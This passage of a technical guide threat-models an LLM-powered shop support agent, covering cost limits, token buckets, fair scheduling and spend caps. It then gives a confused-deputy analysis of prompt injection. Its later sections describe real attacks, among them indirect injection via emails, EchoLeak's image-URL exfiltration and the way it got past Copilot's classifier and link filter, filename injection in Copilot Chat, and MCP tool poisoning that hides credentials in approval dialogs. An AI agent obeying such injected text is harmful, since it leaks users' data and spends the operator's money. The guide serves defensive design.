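Marshall and colleagues give an older example, in which trolls use a word so offensively that the system bans it. People whose names match the word then lose service. Suppose people send the shop many abusive messages containing the word "Savage", and a filter that learns from reported messages starts to block the word. A customer called Ms Savage can no longer ask about her order, because her name is in the order record. She may get the same refusal every time she tries, even though she hasn't done anything unusual.

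This kind of denial of service improves some of the shop's figures, because refused requests use few tokens, which lowers the bill and the average reply time. The first sign is a rise in the share of requests refused, especially on one topic or among customers with something in common. To find the cause, the team can send the customer's question from a refused request through the filter alone. If the question passes, the cause is in the text that the program added, and the team can add the retrieved documents back one at a time to find which one causes the refusal. If the question fails by itself, the customer may have asked for something the filter should block, or the filter may be too strict. A faulty filter update usually raises refusals across many topics from the time of its release. More honest use raises the number of refusals but shouldn't change the share much.

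### Alarms that use up reviewers

Reviewers can be overloaded too. Suppose the shop sends suspicious conversations to an employee who needs two minutes for each, so she can review 30 an hour. An attacker who sets off 300 alarms in an hour gives her ten hours of work. At the ordinary price, those 300 conversations cost the shop $3.30, so the bill looks normal. A real fraud case that arrives in the same hour may wait until the next day.

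Even an accurate detector produces a lot of work on a busy service. If the growth rule's false alarm rate of 0.19% held for the shop, 10,000 conversations a day would produce about 19 false alarms, or 38 minutes of reviewing, and an attacker would add more.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP's security, warns that agents' long logs may cause alert fatigue, but gives no measurements. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, describe a related problem in which people who are often asked to approve an agent's tool calls get into the habit of approving them without reading carefully. If the shop's employee approves a refund that way, a threat that began as denial of service has led to elevation of privilege.

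When alarms overload the employee who reviews them, the queue of unreviewed cases grows first. She may then spend less time on each case and approve a larger share, which a manager could easily mistake for good work. The team can also add a few known bad cases to the queue, and if she approves them, she no longer has time to read what she is approving. Alarms from an attack often share an account, a document or a pattern of wording, while those from a badly set detector tend to begin when somebody changes its threshold. During a sale, alarms should rise roughly in line with conversations.

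## Setting rate limits, input limits and budgets

An attacker who has found a request that uses a lot of resources can send it repeatedly, so the team has to limit total use. The usual tool is a rate limit, which caps how much one person or program may use in a given period. Many services count requests, which works as long as all requests use about the same amount of resources.

The shop's requests don't all cost the same. An account limited to 60 requests a minute could send 86,400 a day, which would cost $950 at the ordinary price of 1.1 cents each. A request with 100,000 tokens of input and 30,000 of output costs 50 cents, so 86,400 of them would cost $43,200. The shop's provider quota would allow only ten of these larger requests a minute, but they would still cost $7,200 a day.

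Lowering the number of requests allowed is a clumsy remedy. To keep the cost of such an account to $30 a day, the shop would have to limit it to 60 requests a day, although $30 would pay for about 2,700 ordinary requests.

### Capping the size of a call

Size caps are simple and help immediately. If the shop limits each call to 20,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, including hidden reasoning, the most expensive call would cost 6 cents (4 for input and 2 for output). At 60 calls a minute, that would be $5,184 a day.

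The input cap has to apply to the whole prompt the prompt builder assembles, including search results. If the builder cuts off whatever doesn't fit, it may remove the system prompt or the customer's question. It's safer to give each source its own share, such as 3,000 tokens for the customer's message and 12,000 for search results, and to have the search tool return only what fits.

The customer who wants a summary of all her old emails can't get one in a single request, because they come to nearly 98,000 tokens. The assistant could summarise them in six batches, but that would cost at least 22 cents.

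### A token bucket charged in money

A token bucket is a rate limiter with an allowance that refills at a fixed rate, up to a maximum. Each request uses some of the allowance. The name is unrelated to text tokens. Anthropic's *Rate limits* describes the same algorithm for the company's own service, where capacity refills continuously instead of all at once at the start of each minute.

The shop can charge its bucket in money. Each account starts with 10 cents and gets back 2 cents a minute until the bucket is full again. Before and after each call to the model, the agent program does the following:

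1. It adds the refill since the last update, up to the 10-cent maximum.
2. It counts the tokens in the assembled prompt and refuses the call if there are more than 20,000.
3. It works out the most the call could cost, which is the price of the input plus the price of 2,000 output tokens.
4. It refuses the call if the balance is smaller than that amount. Otherwise, it subtracts the amount as a reservation.
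5. It sends the call with the output cap set to 2,000 tokens.
6. It reads the actual token counts in the provider's response and puts the unused part of the reservation back.

An ordinary call with 3,000 tokens of input reserves 2.6 cents but costs 1.1 cents, so the other 1.5 cents are refunded. A customer with a full bucket can make seven such calls in quick succession, then nearly two a minute indefinitely.

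The reservation matters when calls arrive together. If the program charged only after each call, an attacker could send a hundred 6-cent calls at once. The program would accept them all because the bucket would still be full, and they would cost $6. With reservations, the first call leaves 4 cents in the bucket and the program refuses the other 99. The program has to check the balance and subtract from it in one indivisible operation, because otherwise it could accept two calls against the same balance.

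The team also needs a rule for calls that fail. Google's *Billing* explains that the company doesn't charge for tokens when a request to its Gemini models fails with a 400 or 500 error, although the request still counts against the quota. The shop could then return the whole reservation. If the program cancels a response partway, it may never receive a final token count, so it should keep the reservation.

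### What the bucket stops

An account can cost at most $28.90 in a day, which is the initial 10 cents plus 2 cents for each of the day's 1,440 minutes.

The next table follows the 20-step loop from the previous section, with 500 tokens of output a step, and ignores refill.

| Step | Input tokens | Balance before | Reservation | Actual cost | Balance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 10.0¢ | 2.6¢ | 1.1¢ | 8.9¢ |
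| 2 | 5,000 | 8.9¢ | 3.0¢ | 1.5¢ | 7.4¢ |
| 3 | 7,000 | 7.4¢ | 3.4¢ | 1.9¢ | 5.5¢ |
| 4 | 9,000 | 5.5¢ | 3.8¢ | 2.3¢ | 3.2¢ |
| 5 | 11,000 | 3.2¢ | 4.2¢ | Refused | 3.2¢ |

The loop stops after four steps and costs 6.8 cents instead of 98. In practice, it might get a little further, because the balance would regain the missing cent in half a minute. If the agent program waited for a refill whenever the balance was too low, the loop would reach nine steps in about eight minutes and cost 24 cents. The tenth call would have 21,000 tokens of input, so the input cap would end the run.

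A legitimate long task stops at the same point. A customer who asks the assistant to check a dozen old orders for a duplicate charge may need ten steps, and the bucket limits her run just as it would a loop. The program could pause and ask her whether to continue, which takes her one click and prevents a loop from running on unattended. It could also finish the task at the pace of the refill and email her the answer. Raising everybody's allowance to cover such tasks would also raise the $28.90.

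### False accounts and the global cap

A limit on each account does little against somebody who can open many accounts. A thousand false accounts could spend $28,900 a day if the provider's quota were large enough. With a smaller quota, they would use it up and honest customers would get errors.

OpenAI's *Rate limits* advises businesses to set a daily, weekly or monthly usage limit for each user, with a hard stop or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it. The shop could cap each account at $1 a day, enough for about 90 ordinary calls. Few honest customers would notice, and the thousand accounts would cost at most $1,000 a day.

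The shop still needs a cap on total spending across all accounts, because nothing stops an attacker from opening ten thousand of them. The agent program can enforce this cap the same way, by reserving each call's maximum cost from a shared balance as well as from the customer's own.

When the shared balance runs out, though, every customer loses the assistant. Suppose the shop normally spends $110 a day, which pays for 10,000 ordinary calls, and sets the cap at $300. A thousand fake accounts with full buckets could spend $100 almost at once and $20 a minute after that, reaching the cap in ten minutes. The cap would limit the shop's spending, but customers would be without the assistant for the rest of the day.

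A shorter budget period shortens the outage. With a cap of $30 an hour, the assistant comes back at the start of each hour, but a persistent attacker can cost the shop $720 a day instead of $300. The better choice depends on whether the shop would rather risk the extra spending or a longer outage.

The shop can also divide the cap. If accounts with no completed order share $50 a day and established customers have the remaining $250, new fake accounts can exhaust only the $50. Model providers also restrict new customers. Anthropic may start new organisations with lower limits, partly to prevent fraud, and Google raises a customer to its second paid tier only after $100 in payments and three days. Such conditions make a thousand accounts slow and expensive to prepare, though they don't prove that any customer is honest. The drawback is that the shop's honest new customers lose service when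 somebody attacks the smaller pool.

### Whose allowance to charge

Before a customer logs in, the shop could limit use per network address. This is imprecise because many people in an office or on a mobile network can share one address, while an attacker can spread requests over many. A low limit will turn away colleagues who shop from the same office, and a high one will stop only the least determined attackers. Limits per address are most useful for slowing down the creation of accounts.

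A company that sells software to other companies can also set limits by tenant, meaning the customer organisation that a group of users belongs to. This matches the billing, because the tenant is the one billed. But one employee can then use up the whole tenant's allowance, so the company needs a limit for each user as well.

The provider won't limit individual customers by default. OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and projects, so all the shop's customers count as one client. *Rate limits and quotas*, from the documentation for Google's app-building platform Firebase, describes limits for each user in addition to the project's. Anthropic lets an organisation divide its limits between workspaces. In its example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. The shop could give the assistant its own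 restricted workspace so that it doesn't use up tokens another program needs.

Account limits can also penalise the wrong person. If a stranger's email prolongs the assistant's reasoning, the extra usage counts against the limit of whichever customer's question retrieved the email. That customer may then be refused because of an email she neither wrote nor saw. The shop should keep a running total of usage for each retrieved document, and withhold a document from search when the calls that include it use far more than others.

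### Sharing a server fairly

A team that runs its own model has usually paid for the server already, so it cares more about who waits than about the bill. Most servers handle requests in order of arrival, and a client who sends many requests can therefore delay everyone else. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative, the Virtual Token Counter, in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models*.

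The server keeps a counter for each client. Whenever it has room for another request, it takes the oldest one from the waiting client with the lowest counter. It adds the input tokens to that client's counter immediately, then adds each output token as the model generates it, so it doesn't have to know in advance how long an answer will be. Input and output tokens can have different weights, and Sheng and colleagues used 1 for input and 2 for output in their tests.

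With the shop's prices as weights, the largest permitted request adds 6 cents to an attacker's counter, and an ordinary request adds 1.1 cents to a customer's. If both always have requests waiting, the server takes roughly 11 of the customer's requests for every two of the attacker's.

When a client with no waiting requests sends a new one, the server raises that client's counter to at least the lowest counter among the clients already waiting. Without this adjustment, a client returning after a week would have a very low counter and take over the server until its counter caught up. An attacker could exploit this by leaving accounts idle. When Sheng and colleagues removed the adjustment, a client that had been quiet in the first part of a test got more than its share in the next part.

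They also proved a limit on unfairness. Let *w*ₚ and *w*_q be the weights of an input and an output token, *L* the largest permitted input, and *M* the number of tokens that fit in the server's memory at once. For any two clients who both have requests waiting throughout some period, the difference in the service they receive is at most:

2 × max(*w*ₚ*L*, *w*_q*M*)

The formula doesn't depend on the length of the period, so an attacker can't increase his advantage by continuing longer. No scheduler that keeps the server busy and never interrupts a request can guarantee a difference smaller than *w*_q*M*. When output tokens carry more weight than input tokens, the Virtual Token Counter's guarantee is usually within a factor of two of the best possible.

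A client who has nothing waiting or running is also protected. The server will start the client's next request within:

2(*n* − 1) × max(*w*ₚ*L*, *w*_q*M*) / *a*

Here *n* is the number of clients and *a* is the server's lowest processing rate. The bound doesn't depend on how many requests the other clients send, but it grows with the number of clients, so false accounts weaken this defence too. If 1,000 false accounts and 100 honest ones all have requests waiting, the honest accounts together get about 9% of the server's capacity.

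Sheng and colleagues tested the Virtual Token Counter on ten minutes of traffic based on logs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people try out different models, and treated each of its 27 models as a client. When the server handled requests in order of arrival, response times rose sharply for every client. With the Virtual Token Counter, they rose sharply only for clients that sent more than their share. A limit of five requests a minute also protected the smaller clients, but the server then processed only 340 tokens a second, compared with 779. With a limit of 30 requests a minute, it processed 747 tokens a second, but delays were close to those with no limit.

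One variant, like the shop's reservations, counts a predicted output against each client in advance, based on the average of that client's last five requests, and corrects the counter afterwards. This reduced the average difference in service from 252 to 240, and a perfect prediction would have reduced it only to 228, so the simpler version may well be good enough.

*Equinox* (2025), which describes a later scheduler, argues that counting tokens can still be unfair when two clients have equal totals but one sends many short requests and the other sends fewer, longer ones. This is consistent with how long requests occupy the key-value cache. Sheng and colleagues' method accepts other formulas for measuring usage, so a team could also count how much memory each request holds and for how long.

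Fair scheduling doesn't limit spending. If an attacker is the only client, the server gives him all its capacity. This costs little on a machine that would otherwise be idle, but with a rented model the shop would pay for every token. The shop could still use a fair queue to decide whose call goes next when its provider quota is short, as long as each account also has a budget.

### Limits on simultaneous calls, time and steps

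A concurrency limit caps how many requests an account can have running at once. It protects memory well, but it is a poor way to limit spending. An account limited to one call at a time can still spend $259 a day if each call takes 20 seconds and costs 6 cents.

OWASP recommends timeouts for operations that use a lot of resources. A timeout frees the customer from waiting, but the team should check whether giving up on a call also stops the provider from generating and charging. Retries can cancel the benefit of a timeout. If the shop's program makes three attempts and the provider's software library makes three for each of those, one question can lead to nine calls. OpenAI advises teams to turn off one set of retries or count both, and to limit the total time as well as the number of attempts. It also recommends waiting at least as long as the server's error message specifies, plus a small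 random delay so that clients don't all retry at the same moment.

Agents need a limit on steps too. OWASP suggests limiting both the number of actions waiting to run and the total number of actions. For the shop, a limit of eight model calls per question would be more than enough for an order query, which needs two. Eight steps of the loop in the table above would cost 20 cents. A step limit does little to control cost without an input cap, because a single search can add nearly 98,000 tokens.

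An agent that can start other agents needs a limit on depth, the number of levels of agents below the original one. Suppose each run can start three more, down to three levels. That makes 40 runs (1 + 3 + 9 + 27), which can cost $11.60 together even if each stays within a limit of ten steps. Charging all 40 to the bucket of the customer who asked the question keeps their combined use within that customer's limit, whatever the agents do.

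Any of these limits can stop an agent halfway through a task. If the shop assistant has issued a refund but hasn't yet sent the confirmation, the customer may ask again. The program should record which actions are complete and report them to the customer in a fixed message that doesn't require a call to the model.

### What providers count

Providers measure use in different ways, so the same traffic can fit within one company's limit and exceed another's. OpenAI counts the larger of the output cap and an estimate based on the length of the request. If the shop had an OpenAI limit of a million tokens a minute and sent ordinary requests of 3,000 tokens with an output cap of 30,000, it could send 33 a minute. Lowering the cap to 2,000 would raise that to about 330, even if the answers were the same length. Anthropic counts output tokens only as the model generates them, so a high cap uses no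 extra quota.

Anthropic's standard limits also exclude input read from its cache. This helps agents that are working normally, since they resend the same conversation at every step, but it makes loops hard to detect. The 20-step loop sends 440,000 input tokens. If the cache held all the repeated text, only 41,000 would count towards the limit, but the shop would still pay a reduced price for the rest.

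Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse requests when an organisation's traffic rises too quickly, which can happen well below the published limits. Anthropic may treat a burst of a few seconds as a sharp rise. The shop could have requests refused on the first morning of a sale. During an attack, its honest customers could be refused too, because the restriction applies to the whole organisation.

Google's *Rate limits* describes the limits most like the shop's bucket, because some are set in dollars. Depending on the account's history, Google may restrict spending on its Gemini models to $10, $50 or $200 in any ten minutes, according to the customer's tier. These limits slow an attack but don't make it affordable for the customer. An attacker spending $10 every ten minutes would reach the lowest paid tier's monthly cap of $250 in just over four hours.

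### How fast spending caps act

OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, which send a notification while traffic continues, from hard limits, which make requests fail. A hard limit takes effect only if someone turns on enforcement as well as entering a monthly amount. Hard limits weren't always available. A post on the company's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes an earlier description of the monthly budget as a soft threshold that didn't interrupt requests. A team that set its budget under the old rules should check whether that budget now blocks requests.

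Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a cap on spending for one service in one project. Reaching the cap pauses new requests but lets running ones finish. Groq, which hosts models, warns in *Spend limits* that there is a delay before its cap takes effect.

| Control | What it stops | Delay the provider gives |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hard limit | Requests from the project or organisation | No figure; spending can go slightly over |
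| Anthropic's monthly cap | The organisation's requests until the next month, unless it gets a higher limit | None given |
| Google's project cap for Gemini | The project's requests | Up to about 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud's spend cap budget | New requests to one service in one project | No figure; the customer pays for any excess |
| Groq's spending limit | Requests | 10 to 15 minutes |

The possible overspend is the delay multiplied by the rate of spending. At $5 a minute, a 10-minute delay costs the shop $50 and a 15-minute delay costs $75. At the $30 a minute from the start of this section, the same delays would cost $300 and $450. A slow cap is tolerable only if a faster limit, such as the token bucket, already restrains the rate. Google warns that long agent sessions may run past a project's cap, which can make the overspend larger. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control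 over your Gemini API costs*, which announced these caps, states that customers are responsible for charges during the delay.

A cap can also stop more than the team intended. When a Google billing account reaches the monthly cap for its tier, every project linked to it loses access to Gemini until the next month. If a prepaid balance runs out, all the account's credentials for the service stop working at once. An attack on the shop assistant could therefore disable an unrelated program that the warehouse uses.

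### Alerts, hard stops and reduced service

An alert works only if somebody can respond to it. If an alert goes out at midnight and nobody reads it until seven, an attacker running up $5 a minute in charges will have cost the shop $2,100. A hard stop would have prevented most of that loss, but it would also have left honest customers without the assistant overnight. The shop can set alerts at amounts it could comfortably lose and use a hard stop to prevent larger losses.

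The shop should set its own hard stop below the provider's monthly cap. It can then choose which customers lose service and for how long, whereas the provider's cap may refuse everyone until the end of the month. The agent program should also check the specific error code and stop retrying if the provider's cap is reached. Anthropic uses the same general error type for a monthly cap as for a per-minute rate limit, but without a suggested waiting time, and retries will fail until access resumes.

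OWASP also recommends graceful degradation, which means keeping part of a service running under heavy load. At 80% of the hourly cap, the shop might stop offering long summaries and reduce the output cap to 500 tokens. An ordinary call would then reserve only 1.1 cents, so the remaining budget would serve more people. At 100%, the shop could show the help pages and an order-status page, which needs a database query but no model. The order-status page would be enough for most people who only want to know where a parcel is.

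An attacker can trigger this reduced service on purpose, so it mustn't drop any checks on refunds or emails to save money. The team also has to decide what the agent program does if the limiter fails and account balances can't be read. If the program lets every call through, an attacker can remove the limits by crashing the limiter, but if it refuses every call, the same crash takes the assistant offline. A compromise is to let each server make a small fixed number of calls until the balances are available again.

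### Protecting the limiter

An attacker who can change the settings can get round all of these controls, as happened in the Sourcegraph incident that OWASP cites. According to Sourcegraph's *Security update*, an engineer accidentally included a working administrator credential in a code change on 14 July 2023, and the company's automated checks didn't catch it. Forty-seven days later, somebody who had opened an account that week used the credential to become an administrator of Sourcegraph.com, the company's public site.

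The attacker, or somebody connected to them, also built a program that gave people direct access to the language model behind Sourcegraph's coding assistant. Its instructions told people to open free accounts, create credentials and ask the attacker to raise their rate limits. The program and its instructions drew nearly two million views. Sourcegraph noticed a large increase in use and removed the attacker's access about six and a half hours after the attacker became an administrator.

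Sourcegraph doesn't report an outage or say what the extra use cost. The attacker could also have seen some customers' email addresses and up to 20 licence keys. Sourcegraph temporarily reduced rate limits for free users while it investigated.

In STRIDE's terms, the attacker used a stolen credential (spoofing) to gain an administrator's powers (elevation of privilege), then gave other people more use of the model than the company had agreed to pay for. A stricter rate limit for free accounts wouldn't have stopped this, because the attacker could raise it.

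The shop should keep the permission to change limits separate from the credentials that its programs use every day, and alert a second person whenever somebody raises a limit. It could also set a maximum in the agent program's code that no setting on the administrator's page can exceed. An attacker with a leaked administrator credential could then raise an account's allowance from 10 cents to perhaps a dollar, but not to a thousand dollars.

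Providers' caps need the same protection. On Google Cloud, anyone with the right billing permission can lift a cap that has taken effect, and the cap won't act again that month unless someone increases the amount. An employee who lifts the cap at the end of a busy sale may therefore leave the shop without one for the rest of the month, so whoever lifts it should set a higher amount at the same time. Moving a project to another billing account deletes its spend cap budgets.

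## Finding ways that text gains the authority of a tool

The email that got $80 out of the shop used few tokens, so it would have passed every limit on size and spending. It worked because a stranger's text led the agent program to use the shop's refund credential. The team needs a way to find every tool where this could happen. This is called the confused deputy problem, and it is older than language models. The original deputy was a compiler that overwrote a company's billing records.

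### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept a statistics file in a system directory, recording which language features people used. To let it update this file, the staff gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory.

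The billing file was in the same directory. A customer learned its name and told the compiler to write the debugging output there. The compiler had permission to write to that file, so the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could have refused to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct until the staff gave the compiler the extra permission. To foresee the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

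A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy's compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own permission, and no way to tell the operating system which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have had no capability for that file to give the compiler.

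In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined what it means for a program to be free of such attacks. They related this to information-flow integrity, which roughly requires that untrusted input doesn't influence trusted actions. The basic design of a support agent that reads strangers' emails and can issue refunds makes that requirement hard to meet.

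### The agent program as a deputy

The shop's agent program is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the refund credential and runs any refund request that appears in the model's output. That output depends on the whole prompt, so anyone who can get text into the prompt has some chance of controlling how the credential is used.

The shop's problem is harder than the one Hardy described. His compiler had separate code for writing statistics and for writing debugging output, so its programmers knew which authority each write should use. A refund request contains an order number and an amount, but nothing that shows whether the customer's question or a stranger's email produced it. The Record, reporting on the National Cyber Security Centre's warning about "confusable" deputies, notes that the traditional fixes don't apply to language models. That is true of any fix that relies on the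 model to identify whose instructions it is following, but the dispatcher can still find out who is logged in, because the account number comes from the front end.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of this problem for applications built on language models, and introduced the term "indirect prompt injection". They argued that an application that gives a model text retrieved from strangers is doing something close to running the strangers' code. Most people had previously assumed that the attacker would be the person typing. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Bing's chatbot, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built with GPT-4. Bing's chatbot could read the page a user had open in the browser, and instructions hidden from the user on that page influenced it.

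They describe several ways to deliver the text, all of which have a counterpart in the shop:

- An attacker can leave text where a search will find it. An employee could do this with a help page.
- An attacker can send the text directly, as the buyer did with his email.
- An attacker can persuade a user to paste it. A forum post might promise shoppers a discount if they copy a paragraph into the assistant. The shop's records would then show the customer as the author.
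- A short piece of text can make the model fetch a longer one. The search tool could retrieve a second email this way.

Greshake and colleagues also warn that injected text could spread like a computer worm through applications that both read and send email. The shop assistant does both, and it can write to any address, including the shop's own support address. An attacker's email could therefore make the assistant add more copies of that email to the document store.

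The demonstrations show which attacks were possible against the models of 2023, but don't measure how often they would work. The accompanying description of models as "vulnerable gatekeepers" to other systems has lasted better than the particular attacks. A team can list what each tool would do if the model were misled, even though it can't list every sentence that might mislead the model.

### Subtracting one authority from another

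For each tool, the team works out how much authority an author could gain:

1. It writes down everything the tool's credential permits, then removes anything that ordinary code outside the model would refuse.
2. It lists everybody whose text could be in the prompt when the model requests the tool. The table of data flows already names them.
3. For each author, it writes down what the shop's rules allow that person to do with the tool.
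4. It removes the actions in step 3 from those in step 1. The remaining actions are the privilege that the author could gain.

The difference is *E* \ *R*, where *E* is the set of actions the tool will carry out and *R* is the set of actions the rules allow the author. Each pair of tool and author has its own difference.

The shop's refund tool will currently refund any order up to $500, so *E* is the same for everyone. In the table, we assume that the employees who edit help pages have no authority to issue refunds.

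| Author of the text | What the rules allow | The difference |
|---|---|---|
| The customer in the conversation | Refunds on their own orders | Refunds on everybody else's orders, up to $500 each |
| Anybody who emails the support address | No refunds | Refunds on every order, up to $500 each |
| An employee who edits help pages | No refunds | Refunds on every order, up to $500 each |

The second row covers the buyer who kept an $80 item. As a customer, he can ask the assistant about his own order, but the rules don't let an email to the support address authorize refunds. His email cost the shop $80 because he asked for only one refund. An email listing the order numbers of twenty $500 purchases could cost the shop $10,000.

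The team should then retrace how the email led to a refund and note what the shop can change. The shop's code controls whether the search tool returns a stranger's email in another customer's conversation and whether the dispatcher checks who placed the order, so the team can test and change both. Whether the model outputs the refund request is less predictable. The attack may fail there nine times out of ten, but the email stays in the data store, and the next question about returns could trigger the attack again.

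Suppose the shop adds a check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. The tool will now refund only that customer's orders, so the difference in the first row disappears. The second row gets much smaller, but it isn't empty. If a customer's question retrieves a stranger's email, the email could still cause a refund on one of that customer's orders. The stranger would gain nothing, since the money would go to the customer, but the shop would lose it.

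The ownership check also leaves open whether the shop owes a refund. If the buyer logs in and asks for his $80 back, the check passes because the order is his, even if he hasn't returned the item. If the rules allow refunds only on returned items, the first row still has a difference, and the team needs to record it.

The same exercise for the buyer's email and the other three tools gives the following:

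| Tool | What the email's author may do | What the tool will do | The difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search documents | Add an email, but read nothing | Read every help page and email | Reading other people's emails |
| Read orders | Nothing | Read any order | Reading every order |
| Send email | Write from his own address | Write to anybody from the shop's address | Writing to anybody as the shop |

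Tools can be more dangerous together than they appear when assessed in separate rows. An outsider gains little if the assistant reads a private order record and shows it only to the customer who placed the order. If the assistant can also send email, the outsider can get it to email him the record. The team should therefore look for pairs in which one tool reads private data and another can send data out.

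### A credential that covers too much

The simplest route is a credential with far more authority than its task requires, like the shop's permission to refund any order. CX Today's *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents* describes a more serious example from ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage internal requests. One of the platform's built-in agents could create records in any database table. AppOmni, a security company, found that an attacker who impersonated an administrator could have this agent create a new user, give that user the administrator role and reset the password.

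The attacker got in by impersonating a user, without injecting text. The case still belongs here because the agent's permissions determined how much harm followed. An agent that could write only to the tables its job required couldn't have created an administrator, whoever was directing it.

AppOmni also found that, contrary to common belief, these agents could run even if a company had not deployed them to a channel where it had enabled ServiceNow's AI features. A team that drew only the agents it had deployed would have left this one out of the diagram. The inventory should include every tool that comes with a product, even if nobody plans to use it.

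### Private data that reaches an outsider

A credential can give an outsider authority even when it exactly matches the user's own rights. The best-documented case is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security used a single email to extract private data from Copilot.

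The attacker had to email an employee who used Copilot, but needed no account or access to Copilot himself. The employee then had to ask a question for which Copilot retrieved the email. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote one long email covering many workplace topics, so that it would match many different questions.

The email's instructions led the model to put sensitive information from its context into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, and the request carried the information to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything, which is why Ravia calls the attack "zero-click".

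*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past three defences. A classifier for injected prompts missed the email because the email's instructions read like a request to a human employee. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in an alternative format. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched outside pages on request. That service was also a confused deputy, since it used its approved status on behalf of an attacker who had none.

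Aim Security reported the problem in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June under CVE-2025-32711, the problem's identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Customers did not need to install anything, and Ravia believes that no setting available to them would have prevented the attack. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives the vulnerability's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that anybody exploited it.

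Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so a team that compared its access with the logged-in user's rights would have found no difference and might have called the design safe. The team would have found the difference only by comparing Copilot's access with that of the email's author, who had no right to read any of the data. The procedure therefore needs a row for each author, not just the customer.

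Ravia calls this a "scope violation", in which untrusted instructions make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights whoever starts it, much like Hardy's compiler. Microsoft's advisory describes the effect as information disclosure, while Reddy and Gujral call it "full privilege escalation". The team can record the attack under both categories, since the company lost confidential data and an outsider triggered a search he had no right to make.

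Reddy and Gujral write that before EchoLeak, people considered such attacks largely theoretical, and no breaches had been confirmed. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers against a widely used product. It is good evidence that such attacks can work, but very little evidence of how often criminals use them.

### One tool's output that steers another

Read-only tools, which teams often treat as harmless, return results that go into the prompt and can influence the next request to any other tool. In the shop, the order tool returns a delivery note that a customer wrote, and the text of that note could lead the model to send a request to the refund tool.

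*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes this route in GitHub's coding assistant. An attacker adds files with injected text in their names to a project, and a developer then uses Copilot Chat on it. Tenable showed that the names could lead the assistant to propose running a script from the project, or to send data to an outside website through a browser, a command-line program or its own web tool.

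The developer had to approve the actions, but Tenable found that an attacker could reduce the number of approvals needed by adding more files. Some requests would also look ordinary, because running a setup script is a normal step in many projects.

Tenable contacted GitHub in July 2025. GitHub declined to release a fix, saying that the code editor's Workspace Trust feature should deal with the problem. This feature limits what can run in a folder until the user marks it as trusted. GitHub's position is reasonable if trusting a folder means accepting all its contents. But a developer may trust a project enough to work on it without expecting a file's name to make the assistant contact an outside website.

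According to The Stack, GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin showed that outside data could make the assistant's agent mode steal information or run arbitrary code. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most resistant model in his tests, but he could still trick it reliably. He concluded that people have to monitor the model's actions carefully for now.

For the shop, the second step of the procedure has to include people whose text appears in other tools' results. The search and order tools read text from strangers, and their results go into the same prompt, so the refund tool is exposed even though it reads no such text itself.

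### Misleading tool descriptions

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool server supplies each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. The client, which connects to the server, puts this text into the prompt so that the model can decide when to use the tool. In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in the description. Because the description is already in the prompt, the attack may work even if the tool never runs.

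If the shop adds the delivery company's parcel-tracking tool, the tool's description goes into every conversation where the tool is available. The model sees the description from the start, whereas it sees an email only if the email matches a customer's question. The delivery company is allowed to describe its own tool and report where parcels are. If its description leads the model to request a refund, the company gains the same extra authority as the stranger who sent the email, which is the ability to have any order up to $500 refunded.

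Huang and colleagues used STRIDE to examine MCP and listed 57 threats across five parts of the system, including the client, the model and the tool server. They rated tool poisoning 46.5 out of 50 for severity, then tested four kinds of tool poisoning on seven clients. They assume that the attacker runs a tool server or has broken into one, and that the user connects to it without knowing the attacker controls it.

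Five of the seven clients didn't check descriptions for suspicious content before passing them to the model, and the protocol doesn't require this check. Approval dialogs gave limited protection. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every input to a tool, but users had to scroll sideways to read long values. In one demonstration, the attack put stolen credentials in an input beyond the visible part of the dialog, so a user who approved the request without scrolling would have sent the credentials without seeing them.

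Huang and colleagues found that the same model behaved differently in different clients, so the choice of client makes a difference. They conclude that it matters more than the choice of model, but their test can't establish that, because they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every client except one.

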